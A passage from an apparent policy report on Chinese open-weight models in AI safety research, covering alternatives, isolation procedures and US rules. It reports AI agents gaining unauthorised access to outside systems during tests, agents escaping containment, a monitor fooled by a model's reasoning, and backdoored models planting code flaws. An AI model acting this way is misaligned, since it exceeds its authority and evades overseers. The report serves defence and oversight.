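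### The Western alternatives

Western alternatives improved sharply in the autumn of 2026. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reported on October 7 that several Western companies had released open models within a week. Meta followed with Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American startup Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outperformed the best Western one. Lambert estimates that the new models roughly halved the gap.

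| Family | Sizes (in parameters) | Licence | Training data | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20 and 120 billion | Apache 2.0 | Private | Close to the best open models in 2025, now well behind |
| Gemma 3 and 4 (Google) | 1 to 31 billion | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 | Private | Useful small and medium models |
| OLMo 2 and 3 (Ai2) | 1 to 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Published | Behind the best models of similar size |
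| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | 4 to 120 billion, and larger | NVIDIA's own | Much of it published | Strong for its size |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | 7 billion to very large | Varies by model | Private | Large 4 is strong, but its weights were not out in mid-October |
| Llama 3 and 4 (Meta) | 1 to 405 billion | Meta's own, with conditions | Private | Dated, since the last generation came out in April 2025 |
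| Muse (Meta) | 30 and 816 billion | Meta's own for Spark Open, with conditions | Private | Spark Open is the strongest Western open model |

No single Western model family matches Qwen's combination of many sizes, recent training and a permissive licence. Gemma comes closest for small and medium models. Pythia, from the American non-profit EleutherAI, was designed for comparing models of different sizes and has published training data, but it dates from 2023 and is too weak for research on reasoning or agents.

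Muse Spark Open does not solve this problem, because most university groups cannot run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 408 gigabytes. The largest open-weight model in the system-prompt study ran on four 80-gigabyte graphics processors, 320 gigabytes in total. Muse Spark Open's licence permits internal research, but its conditions also apply to the model's output and to models derived from it. Lambert concludes that it is legally unclear whether developers can safely use the output to train other models. This could discourage a team that wants to publish a model organism.

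Researchers can search OLMo's published training data for the cause of a behaviour, which they can't do with Qwen. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. OLMo is already the better choice for studying how training produces a behaviour, regardless of how serious the backdoor risk is.

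Some Western models are influenced by Chinese ones through their training data. Ai2's technical report on Olmo 3 describes training the model to prefer answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answers from the smallest Qwen3 model. NVIDIA's report on Llama-Nemotron, an earlier line of Nemotron models from 2025, describes training on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral publish too little about their training data for outsiders to check whether they did something similar.

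The two developers that are most open about their data are also the ones known to have used Chinese models' output. This is no reason to avoid their models, because researchers can inspect the published training examples, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that hidden traits pass only weakly between different model families, at least through number sequences. A strict rule against anything derived from Chinese models would exclude some of the best replacements and favour companies that disclose nothing.

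Researchers seem willing to switch when a good alternative exists. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model in the same size class at the same age. After 180 days, the larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model. NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron had 19 times as many after two weeks, while DeepSeek V3.2 never matched the tenth-ranked model in its class. Lambert also observes that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance. Qwen's popularity is therefore probably due more to the lack of good Western models in some sizes than to loyalty to Alibaba.

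### When one family shapes the findings

One can also argue that safety research should rely less on Qwen even if its weights are clean. A result from one model family may hold only for that family, and researchers who all use the same one won't notice.

The best-known example comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which examined a common way of training models to reason. The model attempts maths problems and is rewarded for each correct answer, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random instead, its score on a standard set of 500 problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were accurate. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo.

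A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the training must have brought out something that Qwen could already do. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's tendency to work through problems by writing code, even when it can't run it. It did this in 65% of its answers before the training and in more than 90% afterwards, and the answers with code were more often correct. The later *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that Qwen had already seen the problems in training. Given the first 60% of a problem from the same set, the model could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly created problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

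By then, many papers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen, and some of the gains they reported may have had little to do with the methods. Safety researchers could make the same mistake. A technique that appears to make a model more honest might only revive a habit that Qwen learned in pretraining, and would then fail on the models that companies deploy.

This is a good reason to test findings on several model families, but a weak reason to ban one. Shao and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing Qwen with Llama and OLMo, which a laboratory without Qwen could not have done. A ban could also lead researchers to rely too heavily on another family. If Western researchers all moved to Gemma, for example, they would have to check whether their findings depended on Gemma's peculiarities. Research has concentrated on American models before. According to Dunivin, GPT models accounted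 for 80.9% of papers that used a single family in 2023, and Llama appeared in 58.7% of papers that used several families in 2024.

A journal or funder could address the distortion directly by asking researchers to repeat important results on a model from a second developer. Many already do this, since 64% of the 2026 papers in Dunivin's data used more than one model family.

### Costs that end and costs that last

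Some of the disruption from giving up Chinese models is temporary. A team has to download a new model, adapt its code, repeat its baseline measurements and retrain any tools built for the old model's internals. A sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen, for instance, is useless for Gemma. Switching might take a few days for a simple evaluation and months for a large interpretability project, but the team has to do this work only once.

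Suppose switching models takes two weeks of a researcher's time, worth $4,000. In the earlier numerical example, switching to a model with a 0.1% chance of a backdoor reduced the coding-agent team's expected loss from $4,200 to $300 a year, so the switch would pay for itself in about a year. The same switch would reduce the offline interpretability team's expected loss from $14 to $1 a year, so recovering the cost would take about 300 years. The inputs are guesses, but moderate changes to them would not alter the conclusion, because the two teams' savings differ by a factor of 300.

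The coding team would also find it easier to switch than the calculation suggests. Miller and colleagues found that researchers who used closed models did little more than send prompts and read the answers, which does not require weights. An agent that writes code or searches the web works in the same way, so the team could use a closed American model, which is usually more capable and was harder to hijack in CAISI's tests. Closed models have drawbacks that many laboratories already accept: the team's data would go to the developer, the fees could be high, and the developer might withdraw the model, after which nobody could repeat the work exactly.

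The interpretability team doesn't have this option, because it needs the weights. So the research that would lose most from a ban usually carries the least security risk, and the riskiest uses are usually the easiest to move to another model. One exception is a project that studies how Chinese models behave as agents.

Other losses would last as long as the ban. For example, researchers could no longer build on earlier work on Chinese models. A group that wants to check a published result on Qwen has to run Qwen, since a failure to reproduce it on Gemma might only show that the two models differ. Studying the many model organisms that researchers have trained from Qwen and shared also requires running Qwen.

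Safety researchers would also lose access to the strongest open models. The October releases reduced this loss, and it will shrink further if Western companies keep publishing open models, but recent history is not encouraging. Meta led the field in 2024, then released little of note for more than a year after Llama 4. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that at the start of 2026, the old Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western ones, although Meta no longer updated or supported them.

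*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes how existing products would gradually fall behind without new Chinese models. Western developers and researchers use each new release as a stronger starting point and a source of training data.

Safety researchers would lose the ability to study Chinese models themselves, which no substitute can replace. Millions of people and many Western companies use these models, and their flaws matter even to people who would never run one. Casper and colleagues list testing how well open-weight models withstand tampering as an unsolved problem, and note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers who experiment only on Gemma can't learn how easily someone could disable Kimi K3's safeguards.

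A ban on using Chinese open-weight models in university research would also make the security concerns behind it harder to investigate. Almost everything the public knows about hidden or unintended behaviour in these models comes from people outside the Chinese companies, who ran the models themselves. Examples include CrowdStrike's tests of R1, the attempt to reproduce those tests, and Check Point's replay of the Qwen upload. Government evaluators such as CAISI could continue their work under a ban, but few outsiders would be able to check their results. If a Chinese developer did plant a backdoor, fewer people would be in a position to find it.

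## Sandboxing and isolation as a middle path

A laboratory can keep using Chinese models but restrict what their output can reach. In the expected-loss formula, isolation leaves the probability of a backdoor unchanged but lowers the probability that harmful output reaches something valuable. It can also limit the loss, because an attacker can't use a machine to empty a cloud account if the machine doesn't hold the password. But people use "isolated" for anything from a program with full internet access to a computer with no network card, so a rule that requires isolation has to specify which connections to cut.

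### What isolation cuts

Outbound network access matters most, because stolen data needs a way out. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI agents, describes its testing platform in *Sandbox Network Isolation*. By default, an agent's commands can reach only the other containers in the same test and the cluster's address-lookup service. Researchers must explicitly allow anything else, and each site they allow is also a possible way out. For example, an agent allowed to install software from a public package index might upload data to it. METR's stricter setting can add a proxy, an intermediary that accepts little more than requests to fetch something, but even the address in such a request can carry data.

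Credentials should stay outside the sandbox. On METR's platform, a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the calls to the model, so the agent never holds a key. If the agent needs access to a private site, the proxy can add the password after the request leaves the sandbox. Guidance from the University of Cambridge describes a similar arrangement for coding agents, in which the login token stays on the computer that runs the sandbox (the host).

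Writable storage is easier to overlook. An agent that can write to a folder on the host might change the file that sets the restrictions for the next run. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing framework, therefore blocks such access by default, according to the *Sandboxing* page of its documentation. Researchers can share a folder as read-only and copy the results out afterwards.

Shared hardware is a risk because programs on one machine usually rely on the same kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything else on the machine, including other people's work.

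The last connection is the path from the model's output to trusted systems, such as a colleague's computer or a published code library. A network block doesn't stop somebody from copying a script to a USB stick, so someone has to check what leaves. METR accordingly treats isolation and human approval as separate protections. Isolation limits what an agent can reach, and human approval limits what it may do.

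AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies sandboxing options by the tools a model may use, how well the host is protected, and network access. A sandbox can be strict in one of these respects and lax in another, so knowing only its type is little help in judging its safety.

### Containers, virtual machines and disconnected computers

A container packages a program with its own files and settings but uses the host's kernel. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that the software running containers often has high privileges and access to most of the kernel's functions. An add-on called gVisor reduces this exposure by handling the container's requests in a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

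A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the software separating the virtual machine from the host. A microVM is a slimmed-down virtual machine. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that capable models can often get out of containers with common configuration mistakes, so the institute puts the container inside a virtual machine when it tests for such escapes.

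Containers and virtual machines can have full internet access. Blocking outbound traffic is a separate step, usually a firewall rule, and the machine remains physically connected. A physically disconnected machine has no network cable or working wireless hardware, so data moves on or off it only when somebody carries it.

| Arrangement | What keeps the model's commands in | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
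| Container | Limits enforced by the host's kernel | Excessive permissions, a flaw in the kernel, an open network |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel | A flaw in the separating software, a writable shared folder, an open network |
| Machine with outbound traffic blocked | A firewall | A wrong or forgotten rule, or an allowed site that accepts uploads |
| Physically disconnected machine | The absence of any connection | Somebody carries out a harmful file |

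Researchers can combine these arrangements. Running a container on a disconnected machine gives the outside world no extra protection, but it can stop a faulty script from deleting the experiment's data.

### A procedure for running a downloaded model

The steps below apply to any open-weight model. The first five deal with the files, and the last three with what happens when the model runs.

1. Download the model from the developer's own repository, using a computer that holds no passwords. Fogel and colleagues note that users treat high download counts as a sign of safety, although nothing guarantees that the template in a redistributed file matches the original. A group that needs a compressed copy can make one from the original weights. This closes the channel for tampering by third parties but does nothing about the developer, and the group should test the compressed copy too, since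 compression can activate planted behaviour.

2. Record a cryptographic hash of every file, which is a checksum that nobody can feasibly forge, and compare it with the published value. A mismatch reveals a corrupted or swapped file, and the record lets the group find out later whether it used a version that turned out to be harmful. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list signed files as a defence, because a signature shows who published them. The surrounding software needs the same care. The name of a container image can refer to a different image after an update, and AISI describes how to pin the exact version by its hash. A pinned image receives no security fixes until somebody changes the hash.

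3. Use a data-only format such as safetensors, which closes the channel for code hidden in the weight file. If a model exists only in an older format, the group can convert it on a disposable machine with no network.

4. Refuse remote code by leaving off the setting that lets the loading software run Python files from the repository. Some models, such as R1, won't load without it. In that case, a researcher should read the files, save that exact version and run it only where it has no connection and no secrets.

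5. Inspect the chat template. The malicious additions that Fogel and colleagues tested took up fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds, so a line-by-line comparison by software is more reliable than reading. Comparing the template with the developer's original closes the channel for hidden instructions added by a redistributor. A researcher who distrusts the developer must read the original as well, which is at least possible with a template.

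6. Run the model without outbound network access or secrets, which closes the main channel for theft. It also helps to remove names and other identifying details, because an agent in one of AISI's network-restricted sandboxes worked out who was running it.

7. Log prompts, outputs, commands and attempted connections, and store the logs where the model can't change them. Logging closes no channel, but it can show that one was open. If somebody later discovers a trigger, the group can search its old prompts for it. An empty log is not proof that nothing happened, and METR warns that its own proxy's log can lose records.

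8. Review code before it leaves the isolated machine. Ideally, the reviewer is not the person who asked the model for the code. Other results should leave as plain numbers or text. This narrows the path to trusted systems, but only as far as the reviewer notices what is wrong.

The sixth step is easy to get wrong because a sandbox may not contain the model itself. Inspect keeps the model and the testing program outside the sandbox and sends only the model's commands into it. The sandbox's network block therefore doesn't cover the program that loads the model, including any custom Python code used to load it. If a group runs the model on its own hardware, the loading program needs a network block too.

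### Matching the isolation to the use

The costs in the table are rough estimates for a group that already has a machine that can run the model. They are based on a rate of $2,000 a week for a researcher's time, as in the earlier calculation about switching models.

| Use | Suitable isolation | Extra cost | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations offline | Outbound traffic blocked, or a disconnected machine if one is available | Half a day ($200) | Installing software during a run |
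| Fine-tuning and building model organisms | The same, with a separate check before anything is published | One day ($400) | Automatic uploads of finished models |
| Judging answers or generating training data | The same, with hand-checks and a second model from another developer | Two days ($800) and about twice the computing | Speed |
| Running code that the model wrote | A container with gVisor or a virtual machine, no network, and code review | Two days ($800), then perhaps half an hour per script | Quick reuse of scripts |
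| Agentic use inside a sandbox | A virtual machine, no network or a few named sites, and live monitoring | Two weeks ($4,000) | Web search, some software and some speed |
| Agentic use with credentials and internet access | Temporary accounts with narrow permissions, named sites, and a person who approves risky actions | Two weeks ($4,000) and someone's time during every run | Much of the agent's independence |

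For the coding-agent team in the earlier example, the investment is reasonable even on financial grounds. If a sandbox and temporary accounts lower the probability that a harmful output reaches something valuable from 50% to 5%, the expected loss falls from $4,200 to $420 a year, and $4,000 of work pays for itself in about 13 months. Switching to a more trusted model lowered the loss slightly further, to $300, but that calculation left out outsiders who hijack the agent. Isolation also limits the damage from them. A team that did both would face an expected loss of about $30 from backdoors.

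Free tools reduce the work of setting up a sandbox. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, replaced its own evaluation software with Inspect after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. AISI reports this in its June 2026 announcement of an engineering playbook. The playbook covers how to match containment to risk and how to host the largest open-weight models.

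The loss of function can be more annoying than the expense. METR's *Isolation Levels* reports that a loop starting one small program after another managed about 35 a second on a microVM with half a processor core and a strict network setting, compared with about 410 on a more open setting. With 64 such loops running at once, the difference disappeared. On another of METR's microVM types, some web browsers fail unless the researcher turns off their built-in protection, and older 32-bit programs don't run by default.

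Graphics processors (GPUs) are a bigger obstacle, because language models usually need them. None of METR's hardened sandboxes provides GPU access, so a task that needs a GPU runs in an ordinary container. This is a limit of METR's platform, not of sandboxing in general, since Google Cloud recommends its own sandbox for GPU-heavy work and for third-party models. The limit also matters less because the model can run on a GPU machine while the commands it requests run in a sandbox without one, which is how Inspect divides the work. The problem remains for agents that train other models, because their commands need the GPU.

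A sandbox can also distort the research. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and report no error when they discard the rest. A researcher who counts results in longer output could get a wrong total even if the model has no backdoor. Writing the output to a file avoids this.

### A small group on a shared cluster

Suppose five university researchers share a computing cluster with several hundred other people. They study Qwen's activations and occasionally run short programs that Qwen has written. They can't unplug the cluster or change its firewall, and a mistake could affect other groups.

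The activation work is the easier part. One researcher downloads the weights, checks the hashes and puts the files in a read-only folder. The jobs then run with no passwords in their settings and can write to only one folder. The group has to ask the administrators to block outbound traffic for these jobs. This is a modest request because reading activations requires no network connection once the software is installed.

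Qwen's programs are better kept off the cluster. They are short and need no GPU, so the group can run them in a microVM on one of its own computers. In the set-up Cambridge describes, programs inside the sandbox can access the project's folder but not the host's other files, its other programs or secrets that nobody has passed in. They can still reach the network unless the network policy forbids it, so the group has to set that policy too.

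If the programs have to run on the cluster, administrators can enforce the rules for everyone. Kubernetes is the most widely used software for managing containers, and its *Agent Sandbox* project includes a policy that rejects any sandbox that lacks gVisor or uses the host's network connection, so users in a hurry can't skip these protections. Google Cloud also advises limiting memory and processor use so that a faulty program can't slow down everyone else's work. In some configurations, it also advises blocking access to the cluster's internal metadata service.

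All this might take three days of a researcher's time ($1,200) and one day of an administrator's. If the university can't block outbound traffic, the group could rent a separate GPU machine and set the firewall itself. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 200 hours of experiments would cost $600. Both sums are significant for a small group, but far below the cost of repeating months of interpretability work on another model.

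This group should not give a Qwen agent internet access and a cluster password. The group has nobody to watch the agent while it works, and a closed model could do most such tasks without putting the group's interpretability research at risk. The closed model would also need a sandbox.

### What isolation cannot prevent

Isolating a model does not protect against false results, such as biased scores from a model used as a judge. Repeating the work on a model from another developer is a better safeguard, and it takes the same effort whether or not the first model was isolated.

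Code review is also imperfect. Suppose a reviewer catches an optimistic 90% of subtle security flaws, and a backdoored model hides one flaw in each of ten scripts. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The reviewer would probably catch several of the others and become suspicious, so a careful attacker would make the model insert flaws rarely. Review works best when there are few scripts and they are short. A group that exports thousands of lines a week can't rely on review, and should write the important parts itself or keep the code inside the sandbox.

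Isolation also ends when a laboratory publishes a model derived from the one it studied. The laboratory might fine-tune Qwen on a disconnected machine, follow every step of the procedure and upload the result. Somebody else could then run that model as an agent with access to their email. Any backdoor that survived fine-tuning would then be in a far riskier setting, outside the laboratory's control. The laboratory can name the base model, publish the hashes and advise against agentic use, or share the weights only with researchers who agree to conditions. These measures are less reliable than not publishing, but withholding the model would prevent others from checking the research.

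These limits matter most to supporters of a ban who worry about corrupted science or about vulnerable software spreading from laboratories. They matter less to those who worry mainly about stolen data, because running a model on a disconnected machine removes almost all of that risk.

### When the settings were wrong

The strongest practical objection to relying on isolation is that people set it up incorrectly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that built the tests had left internet access open, although the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without it.

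In September, Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case, from January. The company had missed it in its first search, which covered about 141,000 test records. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed the open connection until the July review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

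Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had confirmed that the configuration worked as assumed. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block access, and a setting meant to block it is not a safeguard until someone has tested it.

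The documentation for common tools describes several ways a setting can look safe but fail. Inspect's automatically generated Docker settings block the network, but a custom settings file replaces them completely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default. Inspect also offers an environment type called "local", which runs commands directly on the researcher's machine with no sandbox. On a Kubernetes cluster, rules that restrict traffic have no effect if the installed networking software doesn't support them, as ADMIN Magazine's *Kubernetes networking in the kernel* explains. And if a test uses a commercial model that can search the web, the search runs on the provider's servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply.

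A group can detect most of these mistakes by testing from inside the sandbox. Using the same settings as the planned run, it tries to contact an outside address it controls, looks for a dummy password on the host, and tries to write to a folder that should be read-only. All three attempts should fail and appear in any log meant to record them. The group should run the test before every experiment, because a software update or a new settings file can invalidate an earlier result.

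Such a test takes minutes and can make a large difference. If 5% of set-ups are open by mistake, the chance that at least one of 20 is open is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A test that catches 95% of the open ones cuts the chance that at least one goes unnoticed to about 5%.

Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the configuration before every evaluation. The sandbox should have no internet access by default and should connect only to the model, with the keys stored outside the sandbox. Partners should also give the model instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access, which may be false. A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can isolate it further, because the sandbox doesn't need a connection to an outside model.

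Anthropic also wants partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox, under close supervision. If that model might contain a backdoor, its report is poor evidence, because it could omit weaknesses it finds. A model from a different developer would be better for this search. AISI has used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes.

In an incident at AISI, also in July 2026, the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, so testing the settings would not have prevented it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The virtual machines worked, and no agent tried to break out of them. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute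 had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough. It now requires a specific justification for such access and is adding monitoring that can block actions while a test runs.

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, distinguishes accidental connections at Anthropic and Meta, a deliberate one at AISI, and a case at OpenAI in which agents found a way out of containment. In his view, the common thread was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Monitoring has to cover what an agent does as well as what it writes. A new monitor that Anthropic tried out, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious of the company's incidents because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

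If organisations with their own security staff made these mistakes, a university department will make them too. This is a serious objection to running capable agents behind software settings that nobody checks. It applies much less to offline interpretability work, where the model has no tools and runs on a disconnected machine that no setting could reconnect. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended, but it regards isolation as only one of several necessary layers.

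All the models involved in these incidents came from American companies, so a ban on Chinese models would not have applied to any of them. Nobody has suggested that a hidden backdoor was the cause. A rule requiring a connection test before each run would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection, whichever model was running.

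## What existing and proposed rules cover

Most existing rules on Chinese AI respond to the worry that public employees will send data to China. Their effect on safety research depends on whether they cover downloaded weights or only the developer's app and API, and on whether they exempt research. A rule that covers only the app and API doesn't affect offline work, but one that covers the weights and has no research exemption bars a researcher from reading activations even on a machine with no network connection.

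| Rule | Where it applies | Downloaded weights | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department guidance (March 2025) | The department's devices and network, and equipment bought with its money | Covered, according to the University of Idaho | Limited exceptions |
| Section 1532 of the US defence act (December 2025) | Defence Department systems and work on its contracts | Covered for DeepSeek; other Chinese developers need a further decision | Case-by-case waivers |
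| Section 6604 of the same act | National security systems of the intelligence agencies | Probably not covered | Exceptions required |
| US Homeland Security order (2026) | Civilian agencies' computer systems | Unclear | Exceptions on request, none specifically for research |
| Texas list of prohibited technologies (expanded January 2026) | State employees and devices, including public universities | Universities differ | Depends on the university |
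| Virginia executive order (2025) | State devices and networks | Not covered, according to Virginia Tech | A computing centre advises researchers |
| New York ban (2025), as Alfred State College applies it | College systems | Probably covered | Exceptions after review |
| University of British Columbia restriction (2025) | University devices, and personal ones used for university work | Allowed | No exemption needed |

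Dunivin found that, among the 2026 papers that used several model families, Qwen appeared in more than twice as many as DeepSeek did. Yet of these rules, only the Texas list names Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

### The Energy Department's rule on equipment

The US Energy Department oversees national laboratories and funds a lot of university research. On 28 March 2025 it sent its chief information officers guidance on DeepSeek, and in April it told Battelle Energy Alliance, the contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory, to implement the guidance. *Department of Energy Guidance on DeepSeek Flow-Down Requirements* (Wilcox, 2025) extended it to all of the contractor's subcontractors and their subcontractors. These companies had to report any DeepSeek product installed on the department's equipment or on a device that could reach its network. Personal use on other devices was outside the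 department's remit.

The department's ban can affect a university that doesn't work for a national laboratory. In *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, Ewart and Nomura (2025) told University of Idaho employees that the ban includes downloadable "open weights" models. They said it applies to any equipment bought with department funds or connected to a department network, "either directly or indirectly".

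This rule depends much more on who paid for a machine than on what the machine can reach. Suppose a group buys a GPU server with an Energy Department grant and later uses it for a privately funded interpretability project. Under Idaho's reading, the group can't put DeepSeek-R1 on that server, even after disconnecting it from every network. The department's rule would not stop a member from running a small DeepSeek model on a personal laptop, which probably holds many passwords and is connected to the internet.

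The university went further. It blocked DeepSeek's website and API on its networks and the model on computers it manages, and told employees to delete any copies they had downloaded. It allows limited exceptions with explicit authorisation. Ewart and Nomura justify the restriction partly by the need to stay eligible for federal research funding. That is sensible for an administrator, since losing the department's money would harm a university far more than delaying a few projects. The need to stay eligible also gives universities a reason to interpret vague rules broadly, whatever they think of the security risk.

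Although the Department of Energy has one of the strictest rules, it allowed two of its own laboratories to examine DeepSeek and compare it with the alternatives they already had, according to FedScoop's *Department of Energy national labs study DeepSeek*. Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer at the department, did not name the laboratories but described the studies as controlled, sanctioned and fully documented. The studies found some potential benefits, and the department might approve some elements of DeepSeek as a result.

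### What section 1532 bans

Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly US law on defence policy, in December 2025. The most relevant part is Section 1532, which requires one ban and leaves another to the Secretary of Defense. AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, reproduces the section as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

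The mandatory ban gave the Secretary 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the Defense Department's systems and devices. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of. It also covers AI from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake. The definition depends on who developed the AI and doesn't mention an app or a service, so it almost certainly includes downloaded weights.

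For other Chinese developers, Congress only required the Secretary to consider issuing guidance. The guidance could exclude AI developed by a "covered artificial intelligence company" if the Secretary decided that the AI posed a risk to national security. A company meets the definition if it is based in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), if such a country has enough control or influence over it, or if it is on certain US government lists. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all appear to qualify, but that has no consequences for their models until the Secretary issues guidance that covers them.

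Under the text, a defence contractor who wants to use Qwen has to find out whether the Secretary has issued guidance against it. Some summaries merge the two bans. AGORA's summary, which a second editor had not yet checked, describes a general prohibition on AI from covered AI companies, which would stop any defence contractor from using Qwen on a defence project.

The rule for contractors applies to particular projects, while the Energy Department's applies to equipment. Contractors may not use a DeepSeek model to perform a Defense Department contract, but the section doesn't stop them from using it for other purposes. The section refers to contracts and doesn't mention grants, which pay for much academic research.

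*Thought Anchors* studied a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's output. A university team on a defence contract would need a waiver to use this model, because DeepSeek developed it. Without further guidance, the team could freely use the original Qwen model. If Alibaba had planted something in the Qwen model, it might well be in both. The team would also need the waiver to compare the two models and find out what DeepSeek's training had changed.

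The Secretary may grant a waiver, case by case, if it is "necessary" for one of several purposes. These include evaluation or testing for national security and "scientifically valid research", a term Congress took from a 2002 law on education research. The Secretary must also take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the risks a waiver creates.

"Necessary" could be a demanding test. The study of censored models that lie about Tiananmen could probably pass it for its work with DeepSeek-R1, because no Western model seems to have been a suitable substitute. A team that just wants an open-weight reasoning model would have a harder time, now that it could use gpt-oss or Olmo 3. That is a reasonable enough result for work the Defense Department pays for. The procedure is a bigger problem. Unless the department delegates the Secretary of Defense's decision to someone closer to the work, few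 people will seek it for a two-week experiment.

The same act sets different rules for the intelligence agencies. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence had 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the agencies' national security systems. That wording covers a chatbot but probably not a file of weights. Although these agencies have more secrets to protect than almost anyone, the standards must include exceptions for research, along with rules for reducing the risk. Section 1532 permits a research exception but doesn't require one.

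### The order to civilian agencies

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order that bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the order's original release date as 24 July, but Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the letter containing it to 26 June. The order doesn't apply to the agencies' national security systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that it also doesn't ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

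The order's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's hosted service. DHS warns that the company collects personal information, that its servers are in China, and that prompts from government users could be useful to Chinese intelligence. None of this applies to weights on an agency's own computer. One sentence does apply to them, asserting that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article written by an AI system, reports that the only research cited for this sentence is a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app, and that the word "weights" appears nowhere in the order's six pages. A flaw in an iPhone app is not evidence about a weight file, and HiddenLayer found nothing overtly malicious in the code that came with R1.

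DHS also ordered the removal of "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but the order does not define "implementations". The phrase covers at least a chatbot that runs a DeepSeek model, and it might also cover NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron, an American model trained partly on reasoning that R1 generated. Brand and Lambert were therefore right to be uncertain about fine-tuned versions.

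An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product has to show a "compelling justification", such as an effect on a mission-critical function. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides whether the agency can keep it. Agencies had to apply within 60 days of the order's issuance. The notice does not make clear when that period began, but if it began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public.

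The order could affect some of the government's work on the safety of these models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, so its evaluators presumably need an exception to keep testing DeepSeek models on the department's systems. The Energy Department's laboratories may be in the same position. An exception for CAISI should be easy to justify, because its evaluators have produced much of the public evidence about DeepSeek's weaknesses.

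University researchers are more likely to encounter the order through a federal contract. DHS issued it under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Guidelines for Export Controls Procurement Restriction* explains that when an order under this law applies to a contract, the contractor may not provide the excluded product or use it in performing the contract. The meaning of "use" is uncertain. After the first such order, against the software company Acronis AG in 2025, the National Law Review wrote that contractors were "left to speculate" until regulators clarified the term. A cautious university might forbid DeepSeek weights throughout a federally contracted project, even if nothing from the model goes to the government.

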